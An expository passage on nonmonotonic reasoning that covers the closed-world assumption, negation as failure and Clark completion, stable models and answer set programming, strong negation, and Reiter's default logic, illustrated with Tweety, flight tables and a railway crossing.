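# Nonmonotonic reasoning and default logic: writing down assumptions that hold until contradicted

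## What does it mean to assume something until told otherwise?

Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will normally conclude that she flies. If Tweety then turns out to be a penguin, they have to withdraw that conclusion, even though she is still a bird and birds still generally fly. This is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can remove a conclusion without contradicting the premises behind it. Nonmonotonic logics are formal systems that specify when to draw such conclusions and when to withdraw them. The best-known ones come from artificial intelligence research of the 1970s and 1980s, because programs that answer questions or make plans rarely have complete information and have to make assumptions. Philosophers had already been studying the same pattern, which they called defeasible reasoning, where *defeasible* means open to withdrawal when further information arrives.

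The step from "bird" to "flies" rests on a background assumption, which is something a reasoner accepts without evidence for it in the case at hand. Here the assumption is that Tweety is an ordinary bird as far as flying goes. Everyday knowledge contains many such assumptions. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and ASP*, a set of lecture slides on answer set programming (a kind of logic programming), gives the examples of a drug that treats an ailment, though perhaps not in a patient who is allergic to it, and a man who goes for coffee at ten unless he is ill or has a meeting. People leave such assumptions unspoken, and programmers often leave them buried in code. Raymond Reiter observed in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) that certain assumptions in the language-understanding programs of his time appeared nowhere in the stored knowledge and existed only in the way the program searched it. A nonmonotonic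 logic puts the assumption into a written rule or sentence, where someone could read it and object to it, though it is not obvious how much that helps.

### Why the inference cannot be a classical one

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, does not allow the step about Tweety. Showing this requires a few definitions. A *theory* is a set of sentences that a reasoner starts from. A *derivation* of a sentence q from a theory A is a finite list of sentences ending in q, where each line is a member of A, a logical axiom, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. We write A ⊢ q when such a derivation exists. A *model* of A is an interpretation (a collection of objects and a specification of which objects each predicate is true of) that makes every sentence in A true. The theory A is *consistent* if no contradiction can be derived from it, which in first-order logic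 is equivalent to A having a model.

Monotonicity is then the following property:

> If A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q.

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), proves this for both derivations and models. Suppose B contains every premise in A. A derivation of q from A uses only premises that are also in B, so it is a derivation from B as well. In terms of models, q follows from A when q is true in every model of A. Every model of B is also a model of A, so q is true in every model of B. Peter Mott, in *Default non-monotonic logic*, points out an often overlooked consequence: if A implies q, then A together with "not q" still implies q.

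Suppose that A contains bird(tweety) and any general knowledge about birds, and that A ⊢ flies(tweety). If we add penguin(tweety) and ∀x (penguin(x) → ¬flies(x)), the enlarged theory yields ¬flies(tweety). By monotonicity it also still yields flies(tweety), so it is inconsistent, and in classical logic every sentence follows from an inconsistent theory. Yet the enlarged theory should be a reasonable description of a penguin. Classical logic can avoid the inconsistency only if flies(tweety) did not follow from A in the first place.

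Rewording the general rule does not get around this. "Most birds fly", as Mott notes, is true but does not make the argument valid, while "all birds fly" makes it valid and is false. Reiter writes out the "all" version, adds that penguins are birds that do not fly, and calls the result inconsistent. (With ordinary quantifiers the three sentences are, strictly speaking, consistent, but only in a world that contains no penguins, which is hardly better.)

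McDermott and Doyle's *An Introduction to Non-Monotonic Logic* (1979) defines nonmonotonic logics as those in which "the introduction of new axioms can invalidate old theorems". The definition concerns what follows from each of two sets of premises, and doesn't require anyone to change her mind over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) distinguishes losing a conclusion because of new premises from another sort of withdrawal, where a reasoner learns nothing new but finds a conflict while thinking through the information she already has.

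Giving up monotonicity would leave very little to rely on, so logicians have looked for weaker guarantees. The one they most often treat as central is Cautious Monotony, which says that if A supports both p and q, then A together with p still supports q. Adding something already concluded should not remove any conclusions. Rational Monotony is stronger. It says that if A supports q and does not support the negation of p, then A together with p still supports q. Suppose a reasoner concludes that Tweety flies but would drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. If she obeys Rational Monotony, she must already be assuming that Tweety is not a penguin, even if she has never considered it. The principle is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1994 counterexample by Robert Stalnaker as a reason not to want it everywhere.

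### Why listing the exceptions fails

An obvious repair is to write the exceptions into the rule:

> ∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) ∧ ¬ostrich(x) ∧ … → flies(x))

The list of exceptions to a rule like "birds fly" has no end. Marvin Minsky used birds in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to argue that logic is a poor medium for common sense. McCarthy's draft reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), repeats the exceptions, which include ostriches, penguins, dead birds, birds with casts on their wings, and others that nobody has thought of yet. McCarthy had already found the same problem with actions. A rowboat will get a person across a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, but however many conditions are listed, somebody can still think of another. This is called the qualification problem, and spending longer on the list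 doesn't solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes that laws of nature have many exceptions that nobody has encountered and perhaps nobody could imagine, so an author who offers a full list is pretending to know more than he does.

Even a complete list of exceptions would not be enough. Suppose that penguins and ostriches were the only flightless birds, and that we know only that Tweety is a bird. To use the rule, we have to derive ¬penguin(tweety) and ¬ostrich(tweety), but neither follows from the theory. As Reiter observes, we therefore can't prove that Tweety flies, although people want to draw that conclusion precisely when they know nothing else about the bird. Having to rule out every exception seems to be the more serious problem, because extending the list only adds more to disprove before the rule can be applied.

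One can shorten the rule with an abnormality predicate, usually written ab, which covers all the exceptions at once:

> ∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x))

Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, apply this to the rule that university professors teach, to which department chairs are an exception. In classical logic, the shorter rule that professors teach unless they are abnormal is as unusable as the long one, since someone who knows only that Jones is a professor cannot derive that Jones is not abnormal. The bird version fails in the same way because it has a model in which Tweety is abnormal and does not fly, so flies(tweety) is not true in all its models. We need a rule that lets us infer "Tweety is not abnormal" from "nothing in the theory makes Tweety abnormal". That inference depends on what the theory lacks, so a new sentence can cancel it, which makes the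 reasoning nonmonotonic.

A *default* is a rule that licenses a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. A reader can check a step of a classical derivation by looking only at the lines it cites, but to check a step that relies on the absence of contrary information, the reader has to consider everything that follows from the whole theory. Reiter saw in 1978 that there may be no algorithm for telling whether a given default applies, because first-order logic has no general procedure for recognizing that a sentence is *not* derivable.

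Conclusions drawn from probabilities are also open to revision, since a conclusion that was likely may no longer be likely when more evidence comes in, so Mott counts inductive logics as nonmonotonic. He reserves the word "default" for logics that attach no numbers and draw conclusions from the absence of information. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace default assumptions. His example is the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. A listener proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, because the puzzle does not exclude one. McCarthy argues that people do not dismiss the bridge as improbable. They settle on the ordinary reading before they think of bridges or sea monsters, and so before they have a range of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This is a good argument that something has to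 pick out the normal case first, but a much weaker one against using probabilities once the possibilities have been identified.

### When two assumptions conflict

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so the two generalizations conflict, and nothing in the information favours either. (In some conflicts, one generalization does take priority. For a penguin, what is typical of penguins seems to outrank what is typical of birds.) This leaves two coherent sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. *Skeptical* inference accepts only what holds in every such set, so it doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist. *Credulous* inference accepts what holds in at least one, so a credulous reasoner may conclude that he is a pacifist or that he is not, but cannot hold both conclusions in a single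 set of beliefs.

Whether credulous or skeptical inference is sensible depends on what the conclusions are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects credulous inference with practical choices, where it helps to see the defensible options before deciding among them on other grounds, and skeptical inference with updating beliefs. Brewka and colleagues add that in planning or diagnosis one often wants the separate sets of conclusions, since each represents a different solution to the problem.

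Reiter at first regarded multiple answers as a defect. His 1978 paper considers a theory with two rules: if A is not provable, infer B; and if B is not provable, infer A. Applying either rule first blocks the other, so the order determines whether one infers A or B. He called this behaviour clearly unacceptable and demanded that the order of derivation not affect the result. His system in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) no longer required a unique result. In it, each coherent outcome is an *extension*, and a theory may have several extensions or none.

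### Where the field came from

Much of the early motivation came from databases and planning. An airline timetable lists the flights that exist and leaves out those that do not. In Reiter's examples, Air Canada had no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow or from Toronto to Bombay, and storing every such fact would be hopeless. Planning programs ran into the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. In Mott's example, Smith is in a room where the door is closed, the light is on and the window is open. He closes the window. A causal law implies that the window is closed a moment later, but no causal law implies that the light is still on or the door still closed. One can write a separate law for each non-change, such as "when someone closes the window, the door is closed at the next moment".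 But this takes an enormous number of laws, and monotonicity means they can lead to contradictions. If we add that someone also opened the door, one law implies that the door is open and another implies that it is closed.

According to Brewka and colleagues, Erik Sandewall proposed a remedy in 1972 using rules of the form "A and unless B, infer C", which apply when A has been inferred and B cannot be. He noticed that these rules could lead to more than one outcome. At about the same time, Carl Hewitt gave his programming language Planner an operator, thnot, that refers to a failed inference. Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) instead argued that traditional logic itself could not deal very well with realistic, complicated problems. Reiter replied in effect that such critics had the wrong logic in mind, since the programs they admired were themselves applying defaults.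 He conceded that default theories lack monotonicity, which Hayes had called the extension property and which all "respectable" logics have. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a special issue to the subject, with papers by Reiter, McCarthy, and McDermott and Doyle.

The philosopher John Pollock writes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that these researchers had rediscovered the idea without knowing the philosophical literature. Aristotle had discussed generalizations that hold only "for the most part". In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a claim to have a contract can satisfy the standard definition and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm argued that a thing's looking red is a good but defeasible reason to believe that it is red. From 1967 on, Pollock developed this idea into a general theory of *prima facie reasons*,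 which create a presumption in favour of a conclusion, and *defeaters*, which remove that presumption. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. For example, learning that Tweety is a penguin is a reason to deny that Tweety flies. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. Someone who learns that all the light in a room is red has no reason to think that a red-looking wall is some other colour, but she can no longer rely on its appearance to conclude that it is red.

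Pollock thought artificial intelligence researchers had paid far more attention than philosophers to how defeasible reasoning works in detail. He found their theories mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naive. The criticism has some merit, because a system that withdraws a conclusion only on evidence for its opposite will keep the conclusion that a red-looking wall is red even when told that red light is shining on it.

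The formal systems differ in how they justify a conclusion that the facts do not entail. Under the simplest policy, a program treats any atomic statement it cannot derive from the recorded facts as false, just as people assume that no train runs at a time the timetable doesn't list. Default logic adds rules to classical logic and attaches a consistency check to each, so a reasoner can conclude that Tweety flies unless this conflicts with the rest of what it accepts. Circumscription considers only the models in which as few things as possible are abnormal. Autoepistemic logic has sentences about the reasoner's own beliefs. It formalizes the reasoning of a person who concludes that she has no sister because she would know if she had one, and she knows of none.

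## When may a system treat what is not recorded as false?

An airline's flight table lists a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and another from Toronto to Montreal. A traveller asks whether she can fly directly from Vancouver to Toulouse. The clerk finds no such flight in the table and says no. In classical logic the table does not imply this answer, because the table has one model in which the Toulouse flight exists and another in which it doesn't. The clerk must also be assuming that the table lists every flight.

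Reiter, in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), turned this background assumption into a definition. A *ground atom* is an atomic statement without variables, such as direct(vancouver, toulouse). Under the closed-world assumption, we add to a theory T the negation of every ground atom that we cannot derive from T:

> CWA(T) = T ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom and T ⊬ A}

We then answer questions by classical derivation from the enlarged theory. Reiter summed up the policy as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". Its opposite is the open-world assumption, under which a statement remains unknown if the theory implies neither it nor its negation. The closed-world policy is nonmonotonic because adding an entry for the Toulouse flight removes the conclusion that there is no such flight.

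The definition refers to what we can derive, not just what the table lists, because a theory may contain rules as well as entries. One of Reiter's examples is a parts inventory with the rule that anyone who supplies a part also supplies its subparts. The table lists Acme only as a supplier of part p1. But widgets w1 and w2 are subparts of p1, so the theory implies that Acme supplies them too, and adding the statements that it doesn't would be a mistake.

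In another of his examples there are four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C), and a table of who teaches whom with four entries. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer under the open-world assumption is nobody, because the table implies no negative statements. To get the intended answer, c and d, we would have to store the eight negative facts as well. Under the closed-world assumption we can find the teachers who do teach B and subtract them from the list of teachers. Reiter proved that similar set operations work for more complicated questions, as long as the enlarged theory is consistent, so we don't have to write out the negative facts.

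A system may treat what is not recorded as false only if we know everything about the predicates in question. If we did not know whether a teaches C, leaving that pair out of the table would amount to saying that a does not teach C. Reiter thought that most applications met this condition. That is reasonable for an airline's record of its own flights, but much less so for a table compiled from several incomplete sources.

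### Why "p or q" causes trouble

The closed-world assumption can also make a consistent theory inconsistent. Suppose T contains only "p or q". We can derive neither p nor q, so we add both ¬p and ¬q, which contradict "p or q". This can easily happen with real information. Reiter describes a database in which everyone is in one of two cities, but only some people's locations are recorded. For everyone else, the assumption adds that they are in neither city.

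The problem does not arise for Horn theories. A *clause* is a disjunction of atoms and negated atoms, and it is *Horn* if at most one of its atoms is not negated. "If b and c, then a" is Horn, because it is equivalent to "not b, or not c, or a", while "p or q" is not. Reiter stated that every consistent Horn theory remains consistent under the closed-world assumption. Let M be the set of ground atoms that follow from a consistent Horn theory T, and treat every other ground atom as false. If M contains all the conditions of a rule, then those conditions follow from T, so the rule's conclusion does too, and M contains it. A clause with only negated atoms is also true in M, because otherwise all its atoms would follow from T, and T would be inconsistent. So M is a model of T. The negations added by the assumption are also true in M, so the enlarged theory is consistent.

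For a consistent Horn theory, we can delete all the purely negative clauses without changing any closed-world answer. This makes the query program easier to write, but the drawback is that the system gives the same answer whether an airline employee has checked and recorded that there is no flight to Toulouse or nobody has checked.

Jack Minker proposed a repair in 1982, the *generalized closed-world assumption*. A minimal model of a theory T is one in which we cannot make any of the true atoms false without violating T. We add ¬A for each atom A that is false in every minimal model of T. The theory "p or q" has two minimal models, one in which only p is true and one in which only q is true. Each atom is true in one of them, so we add neither ¬p nor ¬q. If the language also contains an atom r, we still add ¬r, since r is false in both. The result is consistent whenever T is, because the minimal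 models of T also satisfy the added negations.

Equivalently, we do not add ¬A if we can derive "A or K" for some (possibly empty) disjunction K of other atoms but cannot derive K alone. A consistent Horn theory has only one minimal model, so for such a theory Minker's version gives the same results as Reiter's. Michael Gelfond later observed that databases of this kind can express only a limited sort of incomplete information. We can record that one of several things is true, but we still treat anything that appears in no such disjunction as false.

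### Names and objects

Even many negated atoms may not be enough to answer simple questions about flights. Suppose the table lists AC203 and AC205, both from Vancouver to Toronto. Classical logic allows two names to refer to the same thing, so we can't conclude that these are two different flights. For that we need the *unique names assumption*, which states that different names refer to different objects, so ac203 ≠ ac205, vancouver ≠ toronto, and so on.

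Suppose next that someone asks whether any flight at all goes to Toulouse. The closed-world assumption gives us a negative fact for each flight in the list, but there might be a flight with no name in our language. The *domain closure assumption* excludes this by stating that the named objects are the only ones:

> ∀x (x = a₁ ∨ x = a₂ ∨ … ∨ x = aₙ)

Databases usually build both assumptions into their query programs. Reiter kept his 1977 account simple by considering only named objects, and he gave each type of object a list of constants. Both assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, a customer list may contain the same person under two spellings, so counting its entries gives too many customers even if the list leaves nobody out.

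### Negation as failure

Such negative conclusions can also be used inside rules. A *logic program* is a set of rules written with the conclusion first, so that a ← b, not c means "a, if b and not c". Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, answers a question by working backwards from a rule whose conclusion matches it, trying to establish the rule's conditions from left to right. For a condition "not c", it starts a separate attempt to derive c. The condition fails if that attempt succeeds, and succeeds if Prolog runs out of ways to derive c. This is called *negation as failure*. Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) describes it as an inference rule that lets us infer ¬P if every possible proof of P fails.

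The closed-world assumption depends on whether a derivation exists, but Prolog has to finish searching for one, and if the search never ends, it never answers. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009) give an example in *Answer Set Programming* of a program that reverses lists. Swapping two conditions in one of its rules makes no logical difference, but it can cause Prolog to search forever. For this reason, they doubt that programming in Prolog is truly declarative, meaning that the programmer only describes the problem and does not have to think about how the computer will process the description.

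What is the logical content of an inference from failure? Clark's answer was that the programmer writes "if" and means "if and only if". To obtain the *completion* of a program, we collect all the rules for a predicate, join their conditions with "or", and replace "if" by "if and only if". An entry in a table counts as a rule with no conditions beyond the identity of the objects. For the two flights we started with, this gives

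> ∀x∀y (direct(x, y) ↔ (x = vancouver ∧ y = toronto) ∨ (x = toronto ∧ y = montreal))

A predicate with no rules becomes false of everything. The sentence above, together with axioms stating that the cities are distinct, implies ¬direct(vancouver, toulouse) in classical logic. Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negative facts that follow from the completion.

The completion obeys classical logic, so the nonmonotonic step comes when we construct it from the program. Adding a flight replaces the old sentence with a longer one, and conclusions that depended on the old sentence may no longer follow. I think this makes the program clearer to anyone checking it, because the assumption that the flight list is complete is now a sentence they can read and deny.

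The completion does not always capture what the programmer intended, though. Consider the single rule

> p ← not p

The completion of the rule "p if not p" is p ↔ ¬p, which is a contradiction. Such a rule can arise by accident from a generalization that looks harmless. For example, when applied to the barber, "The barber shaves everyone who does not shave himself" becomes "The barber shaves himself if he does not shave himself." In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so one such rule anywhere in an airline's program would make the completion imply both that there is a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse and that there isn't.

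Cyclic rules cause a less dramatic problem. Suppose that we add flights from Oslo to Bergen and from Bergen to Oslo to our table, and define the cities that a traveller can reach from Vancouver:

```
reach(vancouver)
reach(Y) ← direct(X, Y), reach(X)
```

She cannot reach Oslo, but the completion does not imply ¬reach(oslo). The only flight into Oslo comes from Bergen, and the only flight into Bergen comes from Oslo, so the completion implies that she can reach one city if and only if she can reach the other. This condition holds if she can reach neither city, but it also holds if she can reach both. Prolog does not derive ¬reach(oslo) either, because its search for a proof of reach(oslo) leads to reach(bergen), which leads back to reach(oslo), and so it loops forever.

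Reiter's closed-world assumption gives the right result here. The program is Horn and we cannot derive reach(oslo) from it, so reach(oslo) is false. The completion does not require every true atom to have a derivation that starts from the facts and does not presuppose the atom itself.

### Stable models

In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), Gelfond and Lifschitz showed how to impose this requirement on programs that contain negation. Their method is to guess which atoms are true, use the guess only to evaluate the "not" conditions, and check whether the remaining rules derive exactly the guessed atoms.

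We first replace every rule that contains variables with all of its ground instances. Let P be the resulting program and let M be a set of atoms, our guess. We construct the *reduct* of P with respect to M as follows:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not b" where b is in M.
2. Delete all the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.

The reduct contains no negation, so it has a single minimal model, which we can find by starting with the facts and applying the rules until they add nothing new. If this model equals M, then M is a *stable model* of P.

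Gelfond and Lifschitz illustrate the definition with a program for two-player games. A position is winning if the player whose turn it is can move to a position that is not winning for the opponent. With clearer predicate names than theirs, and with a game that has only one legal move, from position 1 to position 2, the program is

```
move(1, 2)
win(X) ← move(X, Y), not win(Y)
```

The rule has four ground instances, one for each choice of X and Y:

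```
win(1) ← move(1, 1), not win(1)
win(1) ← move(1, 2), not win(2)
win(2) ← move(2, 1), not win(1)
win(2) ← move(2, 2), not win(2)
```

Suppose we guess M = {move(1, 2), win(1)}. Since win(1) is in M, we delete both instances that contain "not win(1)". We then remove "not win(2)" from the other two, which leaves

```
move(1, 2)
win(1) ← move(1, 2)
win(2) ← move(2, 2)
```

From move(1, 2), we can derive win(1) and nothing else. These two atoms make up the set we guessed, so M is stable, and it is the program's only stable model. If we had guessed {move(1, 2), win(2)} instead, we would have deleted the only instance that could give us win(1), and no rule would have given us win(2). We would have been left with {move(1, 2)}, which doesn't match that guess.

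If we add a legal move back, move(2, 1), the program has two stable models, each containing both moves. Only position 1 is winning in one model, and only position 2 in the other. If we guess that neither position is winning, we can derive from the reduct that both are, and if we guess that both are winning, we can derive neither. The smallest example of this pattern is the pair p ← not q and q ← not p, with stable models {p} and {q}. This is essentially the pair of rules that Reiter called unacceptable in 1978.

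In the actual game, the players could now move back and forth forever without either winning, so neither stable model describes the game correctly. Gelfond and Lifschitz acknowledged that their reading of the rule assumed a game without loops. They regarded a program as meaningful only if it had exactly one stable model, because they saw no reasonable way to choose between models in such symmetric examples.

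Stable models handle the earlier test cases better than the completion does. The reachability program contains no negation, so it is its own reduct, and its only stable model includes Vancouver, Toronto and Montreal but not Oslo or Bergen. The direction of a rule also matters under stable models. Classically, "if not p, then q" is equivalent to "p or q", and Reiter's assumption makes both inconsistent. The program q ← not p has only the stable model {q}, because no rule lets us derive p.

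The rule p ← not p has no stable model. If we guess that p is false, we can derive it, and if we guess that p is true, we no longer can. This avoids the contradiction, but adding one such rule to the flight program leaves the whole program without a stable model, even if p has nothing to do with flights. The *well-founded semantics*, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf developed at about the same time, prevents this by allowing atoms to be undefined. It leaves p undefined and keeps the answers about flights. It also makes both positions in the looping game undefined, which seems right for a game that nobody wins.

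Lifschitz notes in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that several people independently had the idea of stable models. They included Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux, and the philosopher Kit Fine, who called stable models "felicitous models" and used them to explain negation in Prolog.

### Programs with many answers

Programmers later found a use for programs with several stable models. In *answer set programming*, we write a program whose stable models (or *answer sets*) are the solutions to a problem, and a separate program called a solver finds them. Eiter and colleagues use Sudoku as their first example. The programmer describes a correctly completed grid, and the solver finds one. The order of the rules, and of the conditions within them, does not affect the answer sets, unlike in Prolog, where it can determine whether we get an answer.

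Suppose that an airport has to assign flight AC203 to gate 1 or gate 2. We can express the choice with two rules:

```
gate(ac203, 1) ← not gate(ac203, 2)
gate(ac203, 2) ← not gate(ac203, 1)
```

If we write a similar pair for AC205, there are four stable models, one for each combination of gates. To prevent both flights from using gate 1, we can add

> clash ← gate(ac203, 1), gate(ac205, 1), not clash

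When both flights are at gate 1, this rule reduces to clash ← not clash, which eliminates the stable model. Otherwise it has no effect. A similar rule for gate 2 leaves two stable models, which are the two acceptable assignments. The paradoxical rule is therefore useful for ruling out unwanted assignments, although solvers provide a shorter notation for such constraints.

It is easy to check whether a given set of atoms is a stable model of a ground program, but deciding whether the program has a stable model is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Solvers such as Smodels, DLV and Clasp can still handle large problems, and their developers have compared them in a regular competition since 2007.

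### No known train, and known to be no train

None of this settles whether failing to derive something is a good reason to treat it as false. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Classical negation in logic programs and disjunctive databases*, a 1991 paper, give the example of a driver at a railway crossing. We might write the rule for crossing as

> cross ← not train

This rule allows the driver to cross if we cannot derive from the program that a train is coming. If a building blocks his view of the tracks, we cannot derive this even when a train is coming, so the rule still allows him to cross. The Georgia Department of Driver Services, in *Railroad-highway Crossings*, instructs drivers to cross only if they can see far enough down the track to "know for certain" that no train is approaching.

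We therefore need a second kind of negation. *Strong negation* (which the 1991 paper calls classical negation), written ~train here, means that it is false that a train is coming. We can derive it only from a fact or rule that supports it, as we would with any other conclusion. The safer rule is then

> cross ← ~train

A consistent answer set can now contain train, ~train or neither, but not both. Whether a train is coming can therefore be answered yes, no or unknown, whereas an ordinary logic program with a single stable model gives only yes or no. If the answer is unknown, the rule "cross ← not train" allows the driver to cross, but "cross ← ~train" does not.

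The programmer can still make the closed-world assumption, but she has to make it for each predicate separately. The following rule closes the flight table:

> ~direct(X, Y) ← not direct(X, Y)

We now know that there is no flight to Toulouse, while the train remains an open question. Someone who suspects that the table is incomplete can find this line and remove it. The programmer can also attach conditions to the assumption. At the crossing, for example, she might write

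> ~train ← clear_view, not train

so that seeing no train counts as evidence that there is none only if the driver has a clear view of the tracks. This comes close to the instruction in the Georgia manual. It also shows a reader what would make the inference a bad one, which neither "cross ← not train" nor a closed-world assumption for the whole program does. Writing it down does not guarantee that clear_view is accurate, of course, and a sensor that reports a clear view in thick fog would bring back the original problem.

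A program sometimes needs to consider both the possibility that an atom is true and the possibility that it is false. *A Functional View of Strong Negation in Answer Set Programming* (Bartholomew and Lee, 2013) does this in a program that moves blocks around on a table. It uses rules of the form p ← not ~p and ~p ← not p for the blocks' initial positions, so that each stable model contains one possible arrangement. With only ~p ← not p, every block would by default have been nowhere. The paper also quotes Lifschitz's distinction between "symmetric" predicates, where the answer set contains ~p(a) if a does not have the property, and "asymmetric" ones, where it just doesn't contain p(a). A person reading an answer set needs to know which convention the programmer used, because a missing p(a) means "false" if p is asymmetric but may mean "unknown" if p is symmetric.

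### Open and closed worlds

The choice between open and closed worlds also matters for data on the web. In this context, an *ontology* is a set of logical statements about the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Ontologies are usually written in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which makes the open-world assumption because no website can be relied on to contain all the information about its subject. OWL also doesn't make the unique names assumption, since two websites may use different names for the same thing.

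Suppose an ontology contains the statement that every flight has exactly one carrier, and the data include a flight with no carrier listed. An OWL reasoner infers that the flight has a carrier that the data do not identify. If the data list two carriers for a flight, the reasoner infers that they are the same company under two names, unless something else in the ontology excludes this. Both inferences are correct, but the reasoner reports no error in either case, which will disappoint anyone who wrote the statement to catch errors in the data.

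Languages for validating data, such as SHACL (the Shapes Constraint Language), fill this gap. A validator uses only the data it has. It counts the carriers recorded for each flight and reports one error for the flight with none and another for the flight with two. People often use a validator on the same data as a tool that works out what must be true of the flights. The two are compatible because the validator only checks whether the records are in order. It is therefore a mistake to treat its report of a missing carrier as evidence that the flight has no carrier.

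A planning program often needs an assumption between the open-world and closed-world ones. Suppose a program that manages files must back up every file in a folder called "reports". Under the open-world assumption, it could never conclude that it had finished, because there might always be another file missing from its records. Under the closed-world assumption, it would treat every folder it had not yet examined as empty, so it would stop immediately without backing anything up.

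The solution is a *local closed-world statement*, which states that the program has complete information about one kind of fact. Once the planner has listed the contents of "reports", it can record that the list is complete. It may then conclude that a file missing from the list is not in the folder, while the contents of other folders remain unknown. The planner also doesn't need to list the folder again before each step.

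A statement that the planner's list is complete covers only what the planner has checked. A planner with a complete list of the files in "reports" may still lack a complete list of those larger than a megabyte, because it may have no record of their sizes. The statement can also stop being true. If the planner creates a file in the folder, it can add the file to its list and keep the statement. If another user copies in an unknown number of files, the planner has to withdraw the statement and any conclusion that a particular file is not there.

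## How does default logic apply a rule that has exceptions?

The closed-world assumption only ever gives us negative conclusions, such as that there is no flight to Toulouse. To conclude that Tweety flies, we need a rule about birds, and we need to stop using it if she turns out to be a penguin. Reiter's default logic leaves classical logic as it is and adds rules of the form

> α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ

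A default rule means "if we have α, and it is consistent to assume each of β₁, …, βₙ, then conclude γ". The sentence α is the *prerequisite* of the default, β₁, …, βₙ are its *justifications*, and γ is its *conclusion*. The word "justification" can mislead, because we don't have to establish these sentences. We may assume them as long as nothing we accept contradicts them.

Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, gives the example of football organizers in Germany, who expect a game to take place unless there is snow in the stadium:

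> football : ¬snow / takesPlace

Default logic lets people planning a game conclude that it will take place as long as they have no information that it will snow. A classical rule would require them to establish first that it won't snow. If it snows heavily the night before, the default no longer applies and they must withdraw the conclusion.

A default with a variable, such as bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x), is shorthand for a separate default for each named object. TU Dresden's *Default Logic* (2017), a set of lecture slides, explains that if we instead read "for all x" into each part, the rule would apply only if everything in the world were a bird. With separate defaults, we can still conclude that Sam flies after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

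People adopt defaults for different reasons. Most children have living parents, so it is reasonable to assume that a particular child does. The presumption of innocence, accused(x) : innocent(x) / innocent(x), has the same form, but its purpose is to avoid a disastrous mistake, and it would make sense even if most accused people were guilty. TU Dresden's slides give the example of someone who needs a shop on a Sunday and tries the closest shopping centre first, with no evidence that it is open. The written default doesn't include the reason for adopting it, so we can't tell from the default what evidence would count against it.

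### What must the assumptions be consistent with?

A *default theory* is a pair (W, D), where W is a set of facts and D is a set of defaults. To apply a default, we have to check its justifications against everything we end up accepting, including the conclusions of other defaults, because checking them against W alone can lead to contradiction. If W contains only the facts that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, it is consistent with his being a pacifist and with his not being one. We could then apply both generalizations and conclude that he is and is not a pacifist. A set of beliefs that passes the full check is called an *extension*.

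An extension E should contain W, everything that follows from E in classical logic, and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in E and whose justifications are consistent with E. These conditions are not enough. Write Th(S) for the set of all sentences that follow classically from S, and suppose we know only that Tweety is a bird. The set Th({bird(tweety), ¬flies(tweety)}) meets all three conditions because ¬flies(tweety) prevents the default from applying, even though nothing supports ¬flies(tweety). Requiring E to be as small as possible doesn't help, because no smaller subset of this set meets the conditions.

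Reiter's solution is to separate the set we use for checking consistency from the set we derive. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set such that

1. Γ(S) contains W.
2. Γ(S) contains everything that follows from it in classical logic.
3. For every default α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ in D, if α is in Γ(S) and none of ¬β₁, …, ¬βₙ is in S, then γ is in Γ(S).

A set E is an *extension* of (W, D) if it is a *fixed point* of Γ, meaning Γ(E) = E. When E is an extension, using it to decide which assumptions are consistent lets us derive exactly E. The unsupported set about Tweety fails this test. If we take it as S, the default doesn't apply, so Γ(S) is Th({bird(tweety)}), which does not contain ¬flies(tweety).

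The word "smallest" also keeps out beliefs that support only themselves. We can't use the default p : true / p to conclude p, for instance, because we would need p first. (Autoepistemic logic is more permissive about this.)

The University of Groningen's *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* gives an equivalent definition that builds the extension in stages:

> E₀ = W
>
> Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ {γ : some default α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ in D has α in Eᵢ and none of ¬β₁, …, ¬βₙ in E}

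E is an extension if it equals the union of all the stages. The last condition refers to E itself, without a subscript, so we can't carry out even the first stage until we know what the finished set contains. The definition is therefore circular, like an equation with x on both sides. We have to guess a candidate for E and then use the definition to test it.

We tested stable models in the same way. The logic program rule a ← b, not c corresponds to the default b : ¬c / a. Delgrande and Schaub note in *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic* that logic programs with strong negation are essentially default theories whose formulas are conjunctions of atoms and negated atoms.

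### Three theories worked by hand

The simplest theory has one fact and one default:

> W = {bird(tweety)}
>
> D = {bird(tweety) : flies(tweety) / flies(tweety)}

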